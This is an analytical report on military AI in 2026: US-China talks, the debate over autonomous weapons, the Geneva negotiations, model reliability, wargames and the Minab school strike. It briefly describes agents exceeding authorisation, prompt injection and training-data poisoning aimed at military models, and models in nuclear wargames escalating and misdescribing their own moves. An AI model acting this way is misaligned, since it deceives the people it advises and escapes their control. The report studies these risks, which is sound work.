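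*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI makes the current path of AI look inevitable and essential to American dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare this story to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Katzke and Futerman prefer a world led by the United States to one led by China or Russia, but only if the United States remains a liberal democracy, and V-Dem's 2026 report no longer counts it as one.

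Amodei could answer that democracies and autocracies do differ, and that refusing to acknowledge this would not help Taiwan or Ukraine. The coalition he later proposed would also judge members by their conduct, so the criticism applies less to it than to existing government programmes.

Framing AI development as a race may also provoke rivals. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think such language gives Beijing and Moscow good reason to fear for their security. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and worry that American talk of a race could push it to try. They also doubt that Washington is consistently racing, since it lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

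China's public actions are limited evidence of what it does in secret. China is also pursuing ordinary military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. American rhetoric could plausibly affect how hard China pursues superintelligence, but its army would want to make faster decisions anyway.

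*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead. This would be difficult if rivals were sure that the United States was about to gain such a lead and meant to use it. The paper concludes that if they were unsure, credible limits might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

### Whether a lead helps talks

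Supporters of an American lead say it makes agreement more likely because the United States could negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's version of this plan depends on China not attacking while the United States reaches superintelligence, and then either accepting American terms or being overthrown without unacceptable harm. The plan also requires an American government that cares about safety rules, and they see little sign that President Trump's does.

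Nuclear history does not support Aschenbrenner's argument either. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only it had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) dates the start of arms control to after the United States had lost much of its advantage in the early 1960s and both sides' deterrence had become unstable.

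Recent diplomacy gives his view some support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks with China. But Chan also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A lead may make a president comfortable with talks but give him little reason to accept limits.

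### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former American officials told Chow that Washington would learn something about China's progress and weaknesses from such talks. In September the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials from both countries also discussed AI during trade consultations that month.

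The incident channel addresses a real danger. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that stray AI agents in sensitive infrastructure were not an attack it had ordered. The channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers, and the September announcements did not settle either question.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, which the American government funds, reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*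 (2026), Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). As Bessent describes it, the promise is also easy to keep. A general who ordered a thousand autonomous drones into battle would have launched the operation personally, even if software then chose every target, and a small strike might not count as "major". The agreement's main value may be as a public standard that both leaders accept and that officials could later make more specific.

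The competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

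Some cooperation would not need a treaty. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of controlling AI in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The analogy is imperfect because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably could also make it more useful to the Chinese army, whereas permissive action links do not make a warhead more powerful.

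## The case against delegating the use of force to machines

According to Bessent, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that a human should be involved in launching any major operation. Opponents of autonomous weapons are concerned with a later point, when a weapon already in the air selects a particular vehicle or person as its target. They want a human to make that choice too, whichever government owns the weapon. Better machines would resolve some of their objections, but not all.

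### Judgments that the law asks of people

Attackers have to tell combatants from civilians, and this often depends more on conduct than on appearance. Fighters are no longer lawful targets once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and civilians become lawful targets when they start shooting. Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, reports that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubt that autonomous weapons can make such distinctions in real time.

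Proportionality is harder still, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Destroying a fuel truck parked beside a clinic may save a town if the enemy's tanks have run dry on the eve of an offensive, but it may achieve almost nothing if the enemy is already retreating. Sensor readings of the truck would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show how much military advantage the strike would bring.

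Critics have often said that no machine could make these judgments. That prediction about technology looks less reliable now that language models can reason about a surrender or a retreat in ways that the image classifiers of 2013 could not.

The objection doesn't have to rest on that forecast. The legal duties fall on people, so whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to carry them out in advance. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know whom or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Suppose a commander checks that a valley is empty of civilians and at noon sends a munition to hunt tanks there for six hours. At three o'clock, refugees shelter beside the tanks. The commander's judgment was sound at noon but no longer applies, and nobody is making a new one.

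This is a good reason to limit how long and how widely a weapon may search, but a weaker reason to ban it, because very little can change around a warship on the open sea during a ten-minute missile attack.

### Who answers for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so without malfunctioning or misreading the scene, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

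Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous aircraft chooses its target badly. The programmers could not foresee each choice and may have warned the army of that risk. The commander did not pick the target. Nobody can punish a machine in any way that matters to it. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

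One reply is that the commander is to blame for using an unpredictable weapon, much as we would blame someone who let a dangerous dog loose in a playground. This reply works well when the commander was reckless, but less well when the weapon passed every test and then did something nobody had foreseen. In that case there may be nobody to blame, though armies already accept this when an ordinary missile's guidance fails.

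Sparrow's example also depends on the machine acting for its own reasons. A munition that recognises tanks doesn't, so its errors are more like the missile's. A frontier model directing drones would be closer to his aircraft, because it could weigh goals and choose between them in ways its makers had not planned.

The international campaign Stop Killer Robots has turned the argument into a practical demand. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at UN talks in March, holds that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a weapon is a key part of that control. An officer who knows that a drone confuses tractors with armoured vehicles can fairly be blamed for sending it over farmland. So governments can partly close the responsibility gap that worried Sparrow by requiring training, records and published test conditions, at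 least for weapons whose behaviour people can understand.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, went further in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He thought it might be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. A person can grasp what it means to take a life and can hold back, whereas a machine matches sensor readings to a profile. Heyns argued that using such weapons dehumanises everyone they are used against, including enemy soldiers. He asked governments to halt their testing, production and use until they had agreed on rules.

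An artillery crew 20 kilometres from its target already kills without considering each victim, and the shell can't show mercy. Someone decides to fire the shell, just as someone decides to launch an autonomous drone. But the drone's software then applies a description of a person, such as an adult carrying something long, and attacks whoever fits it.

The closest precedent is the anti-personnel mine, which explodes under whoever steps on it. Most countries have banned these mines, but mainly because they go on killing civilians for decades after a war, so the ban gives Heyns's principle only limited support.

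It is also unclear how far the dignity principle extends. A munition that selects a tank by itself kills the crew just as surely as one that selects people. Those who would ban only weapons that select people can argue that a tank is nearly always a military target, while a person often is not. That is a good reason, but it concerns the risk to civilians rather than dignity.

Accepting the objection could also lead to more deaths. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers doing the same job, an army that refused to use it would be responsible for some of the difference. Heyns saw this problem but thought the question of principle remained. Testing the weapons could not settle that question, because it is about values.

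### Wars that cost less to start

Heyns also worried that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Remotely piloted drones offer some evidence for this, since the United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, where it was never willing to fight a ground war. But those drones had human pilots, so the strikes show the effect of keeping soldiers out of danger rather than the effect of autonomy. Body armour and long-range missiles also keep soldiers out of danger to some extent. Autonomy would add to the effect by letting a small staff launch thousands of drones without thousands of pilots.

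The effect should be largest in democracies, where voters can punish a leader for casualties. Russia's government has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so cheap machines might change its decisions less than those of an elected government. This complicates the case for arming democracies first, because autonomous weapons could weaken one of their restraints on starting wars. But a country like Taiwan could also prevent a war by using cheap drones to deter an invasion.

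Cheap autonomous weapons can also spread beyond governments. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Criminals would ignore a ban, but they would find such weapons harder to buy or steal if armies were not ordering them by the hundred thousand.

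### Frightened soldiers and calm machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose research the US Army funded, argues that all these comparisons overrate human soldiers. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) cites an Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating non-combatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking people unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

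Arkin thinks a robot could do better than a soldier because it feels no fear or anger and doesn't have to protect itself. A nervous soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that fails to stop, but a robot could hold its fire until the threat was certain, since waiting would put only a machine at risk. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack against rules from the law of war before the weapon carries it out, and blocks it unless the rules permit it.

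The governor can only apply its rules to the data from the sensors. A rule against shooting people who surrender is useless if the weapon misidentifies raised hands as a raised rifle. Arkin was also comparing real soldiers with robots that did not yet exist. He claimed only that robots could eventually behave better than people, not perfectly, and he later supported a moratorium until they outperformed people. His position is therefore close to Anthropic's refusal on grounds of reliability, though he is more optimistic.

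Much of the benefit he describes doesn't require a weapon that can start an attack by itself. An army could fit the governor to a weapon that a soldier fires, so that the software could only block shots. That would prevent some of the frightened soldier's mistakes and still leave a person answerable for every attack, although it would not help where a human operator is too slow.

Governments that want few new rules make a simpler version of his claim. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported that Washington had pointed to precision as a possible benefit. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting, a Russian delegate tells other states that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, but gives no figures.

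### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides a more urgent argument for autonomy. Jamming often cuts a drone's radio link just before impact, and software that has locked on to the target can finish the attack alone. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, a large gain for an army short of soldiers. Autonomy isn't the only way around jamming, because both sides also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables that can't be jammed. But the cables add weight, limit range and can snag.

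A pilot picks the target for most of these drones, so they are only partially autonomous, and opponents of autonomous weapons don't want to stop them. In September 2026 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on a description that keeps this distinction. Like the American directive, it covers a system that chooses its own targets within a whole class but not an attack on a specific group of targets that a person has chosen, according to the chair's explanation in a UN transcript.

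The chair added that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that can look for another tank when it loses the first would count as autonomous, even if its pilot usually chooses the target. That classification would subject the drone to the rules but not ban it.

Ukraine doesn't seem to regard such rules as a threat. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were ready to. It also reports that Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, while a person still decides whether to strike. Ukraine, which has the most pressing need for this technology, is thus more open to limits than several countries at peace.

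### Targets that software proposes

All these arguments are about the moment of attack, but software also influences whom people decide to attack. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that governments have worried too much about AI helping to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that this has obscured the danger civilians already face from AI used for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. They do not discuss a ban on full autonomy, but their reasoning applies to it, since such a ban would still let a model compile a target list if an officer approved the list.

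The critics start with the training data of commercial models, which companies scrape from the internet or buy from data brokers and which includes personal information about civilians. The same kind of information helps intelligence services decide whom to watch or kill. Nobody has a reliable way to remove it from a trained model, and some attempts to make a model forget a person's record have made that record easier to reconstruct. An enemy could also use the same models, or extract data from them by asking questions, without stealing anything.

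Khlaaf and colleagues add that a military which builds on such models inherits weaknesses it can't see. Attackers could plant false material on websites that companies later use for training, or corrupt the feedback people give a model to shape its behaviour. Armed forces usually trace every part of a critical system to its source, but no one can do that with a model trained on much of the web. They propose keeping personal data out of training and perhaps separating military AI from commercial models entirely. This would rule out most of what supporters of priority access want. Running a model on a closed network, as the Pentagon does, limits who can query it but doesn't protect against poisoned training data.

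The evidence of actual deaths comes from Gaza, where Israel has used three targeting programs. Gospel suggested buildings to bomb, Lavender suggested people, and Where's Daddy showed when those people had gone home. According to Khlaaf and colleagues, the programs rely on personal data and helped to cause heavy civilian casualties. Their paper cites reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants.

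None of the three programs is a foundation model, as the paper acknowledges. In 2024 its evidence about commercial models was largely plans and advertisements, such as one company's offer to write targeting reports automatically from public sources. Reports from the Iran war have since made the concern more concrete. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, counts tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran for which Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems, and more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of that war. The figures don't show how many civilians would have lived if people had drawn up the target lists. The case for a link between AI targeting and civilian deaths rests mostly on volume, because a staff that can approve a thousand targets a day will probably hit more places than one that can prepare fifty.

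A ban on full autonomy would therefore miss what is probably the larger harm at present, which is a reason to add rules about target lists. According to RBC-Ukraine, a draft of the September text negotiated in Geneva would have required a person to check targets set by AI before a strike, but American and Russian delegates removed the requirement during about 15 hours of amendments.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

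The ICRC and most campaigners don't want to ban every autonomous weapon. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," the ICRC's Cordula Droege said, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. The ICRC proposes a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those designed or used to target people directly, and would regulate the rest. Its 2021 recommendations would confine the regulated weapons to targets that are military by nature, limit how long and where they operate, keep them away from civilians, and require a person who can step in.

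This plan would keep missile interceptors legal, along with munitions that hunt tanks in a small area for a short time, but it would ban drones that search for soldiers by their shape or body heat. A weapon controlled by today's frontier models would probably fail the predictability test.

Most governments at the UN talks accept the two parts in outline but disagree about what belongs in the first. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Using such weapons is already illegal, so this adds much less than the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The table compares the ICRC's plan with what the expert group agreed in September 2026.

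| Weapon | ICRC's proposal | Elements agreed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts tanks | Legal within limits on time, place and target | Legal if it can comply with the law of armed conflict |
| Drone that hunts people | Banned | Legal if it can comply with the law of armed conflict |
| Weapon whose effects users can't predict | Banned | No separate ban, but people must be able to understand its likely effects |

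Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that removed ethical considerations, the natural place for Heyns's objection, from the September text. The same changes removed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which an investigator would need to establish who was at fault for an unlawful killing.

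Another cut narrowed the text from international law in general to the law of armed conflict. The elements therefore no longer cover human rights law, which is the law that applies when a government turns drones on a peaceful crowd of its own citizens. A treaty on these lines would do nothing about the domestic repression that Amodei fears.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) blamed major military powers for the previous review conference's failure to start negotiations.

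Support for a treaty had since grown. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November conference open negotiations on binding rules. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted the negotiations finished within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference, up from Human Rights Watch's count of 76 in September.

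Opponents of binding rules took different positions. Russia said that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding document. Its delegate had said at the September meeting that experts still needed to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. RBC-Ukraine also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as opposed to binding rules, although the French delegate had said in September that France could accept a mandate to negotiate. China's position is unclear, because it had abstained only a month before the Guardian reported that it was among the states open to a protocol.

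Democracies are on both sides of this division. The United States, the leading member of Amodei's proposed coalition, voted with Russia and North Korea, while other democracies led the campaign for a treaty.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, 16 November, by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians deliberately stalled throughout the week, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference president said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

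The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty. Nakamitsu is right that states have never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States can block a binding instrument, or any instrument at all.

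The states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks, and the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. A treaty without them could still create a stigma and stop its members from buying such weapons. But members can leave. Burkhalter notes that several countries have withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They include Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, democracies that border Russia or its ally Belarus and cited the Russian threat.

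## Whether current models are reliable enough for war

Amodei refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons because he judges that frontier models are not yet reliable enough, but a model can be unreliable in very different ways.

- The model may state something false, such as naming a headquarters that was never there.
- It may do well on the kinds of pictures its developers tested, and badly on a building under snow or one that the enemy has disguised.
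- If the officer asks what to do, it may recommend an attack that widens the war.
- The officer may accept a wrong answer without checking it.

Progress on one of these failures doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A model that is nearly always right may even make officers less careful.

### False statements

The AA-Omniscience test, run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model that doesn't answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

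These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, with the rest being admissions of ignorance. Suppose two models each answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly. The model with a 59% rate gives 18 wrong answers and admits ignorance 12 times, while the model with a 4% rate gives one wrong answer and admits ignorance 29 times. Both know the same amount, but the second is much safer for an intelligence analyst, who can see which questions need another look.

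Military users often give a model the documents it should work from, which probably makes it guess less than it does in a quiz. Suppliers' models still differ enough in how often they guess to matter to a buyer. Users' preferences are a poor guide to this difference because a confident wrong answer is pleasant to read, so the department would have to measure guessing on its own material.

### Rare targets in a crowded district

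Software that looks for targets can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags, because targets are usually rare. In a hypothetical example, a drone photographs 10,000 objects in a district, mostly cars, trucks and sheds, and 100 of them are military. The software detects 95% of the military objects and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. It therefore flags 95 military objects and 198 civilian ones, so only 32% of its flags are right.

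Better detection would hardly help. Even if the software found all 100 military objects, only 34% of its flags would be right. For 95% to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.05%. The surroundings matter just as much. If half of the 10,000 objects were military, as they might be around an armoured column in open country, 98% of the software's flags would be right. A trial on a range full of tanks would therefore make the software look far more reliable than it would be in a town.

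Unfamiliar conditions make errors more common. If snow tripled the false alarm rate to 6%, the software would flag 594 civilian objects and only 14% of its flags would be right. An enemy can cause such errors deliberately, for example by hiding armoured vehicles among similar civilian trucks. Language models are also vulnerable because they take instructions as text. An enemy could plant a sentence in a document telling any model that summarises it for an analyst to leave out a certain unit. In tests during 2026, agents from leading AI companies also acted beyond what people had authorised.

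### Models in simulated crises

Governments have no record of how a language model behaves in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and, separately, its actual move, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words and did not show the models any ranking. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, which the rival could not tell from a deliberate act.

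Each model played six games against each rival and both sides of one game against itself, for a total of 14 sides. The table shows how often each model crossed the main nuclear thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
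| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. The mildest option any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices.

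GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons on one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and on all eight it played with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn while describing its move as controlled and limited. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, testing a model in calm conditions could reveal little about what it would advise when time was running out.

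The high rates of nuclear use are weaker evidence. Payne compares them with history, but the models were playing a game with a winner and no real deaths, and human players might also use nuclear weapons more freely in such a game. A military staff would normally ask a model for options rather than let it command. These three models were also well behind the frontier by December 2026.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare models with people, using a less extreme crisis. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams responded to a fictional confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of six playing the same game.

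The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire until fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

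Describing the models' simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did, and their simulated discussions were unnaturally harmonious. A staff that used such a model to play the enemy would practise against an opponent with hardly any personality. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

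*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had already found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The models in both 2024 studies are now obsolete, so the exact numbers matter less than the tendency to escalate, which Payne found again in much newer models. The games are a good reason not to let a model decide how to respond in a crisis, but a weaker reason to stop it from listing options for people who will debate them.

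### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

The usual answer to all these errors is to have a person check the results. In the invented district, an officer would go through the 293 flags and remove the civilian objects. The table assumes the officer never rejects a real target.

| Reviewer | Military objects left on the list | Civilian objects left on the list | Share of the list that is military |
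|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Catches 10% of false flags | 95 | 178 | 35% |
| Catches 80% of false flags | 95 | 40 | 71% |

A reviewer who catches one false flag in ten barely improves the list, and even the careful reviewer leaves 40 civilian objects on it. How carefully an officer can review depends heavily on time. One officer would finish the list in about an hour and a half at 20 seconds a flag, but would need more than 24 hours at five minutes a flag.

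The safeguard therefore depends on how often people reject bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

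People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, but a moderate background in AI seems to make people rely on it most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include the many rounds in which the advice was right. For the rounds with wrong advice alone, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting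 for differences such as age and sex.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in training. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. The expert teams' choices in the Taiwan game also did not measurably depend on whether the AI weapon was accurate, though 48 teams may be too few to show an effect.

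The cadets' 8% looks much better than either reviewer's figure in the table, but their task was easier. They made up their minds before seeing any advice, and in these rounds the picture contained enough information to check the answer. An officer working through a target list sees the machine's proposal first and may have no other information. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit. One of the study's authors works at West Point, whose training the paper presents as a likely reason for the good result.

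Better machines could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of studies in which people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct flags in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the crews' organisation routinely left the automatic settings on. This practice meant that crews could rely too heavily on the system even if no individual operator trusted it too much.

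### Drones in Ukraine and target lists in Gaza

Ukraine has the most experience with software that guides weapons, but there is little good data on how well it works. Bondar estimates that 70–80% of drones with final guidance hit their targets, assuming a pilot has already picked the target. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets". Both figures could be right if software is better at following a target than at finding one.

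Neither figure shows how often drones attack the wrong target, such as an ambulance mistaken for a tank. Those errors matter most to civilians. Drones also run narrow vision software, so their record is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Livingstone. Here too, readers can't work out how much of a target list would be right without a false-alarm rate and some idea of how rare the targets were. Commercial claims are even harder to judge. Clearview AI, which collects photographs of faces from the internet, has offered Ukraine its facial recognition system, but Wood and colleagues describe the system's overall reliability as unclear.

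The main dispute about Gaza is where the mistakes came from. Abraham reports that officers reviewed Lavender's suggestions in 20 seconds, which implies that they let errors through because they were hurried. Kahn and colleagues think that account was probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

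If they are right, the errors were partly a policy choice. A program that scores people or objects can produce a list only after someone decides how high a score must be. Suppose a commander in the invented district demanded a higher score, so that the software found only 70 of the 100 military objects but its false alarm rate fell to 0.2%. About 78% of its flags would then be right, instead of 32%. A commander who wanted more targets would lower the threshold and hit more civilians with the same software. Neither account shows how many people in Gaza died because of a program's mistake rather than a decision to accept civilian deaths in an attack on a real target.

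### The school in Minab

The best-documented case is from 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 staff. Other counts of the children killed are slightly higher.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation, all speaking anonymously, described a chain of mistakes.

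1. American intelligence had listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system that had no connection to the main database for choosing targets.
3. Before the war, planners loaded the old entry into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day. Maven condensed into minutes much of the staff work on target lists that used to take hours.
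4. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams looked at the site. Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, and the one at Central Command, which ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one.

The officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to warn them about out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning.

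Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but former officials quoted by Livingstone also blamed people and stale data rather than AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system chose the school by itself.

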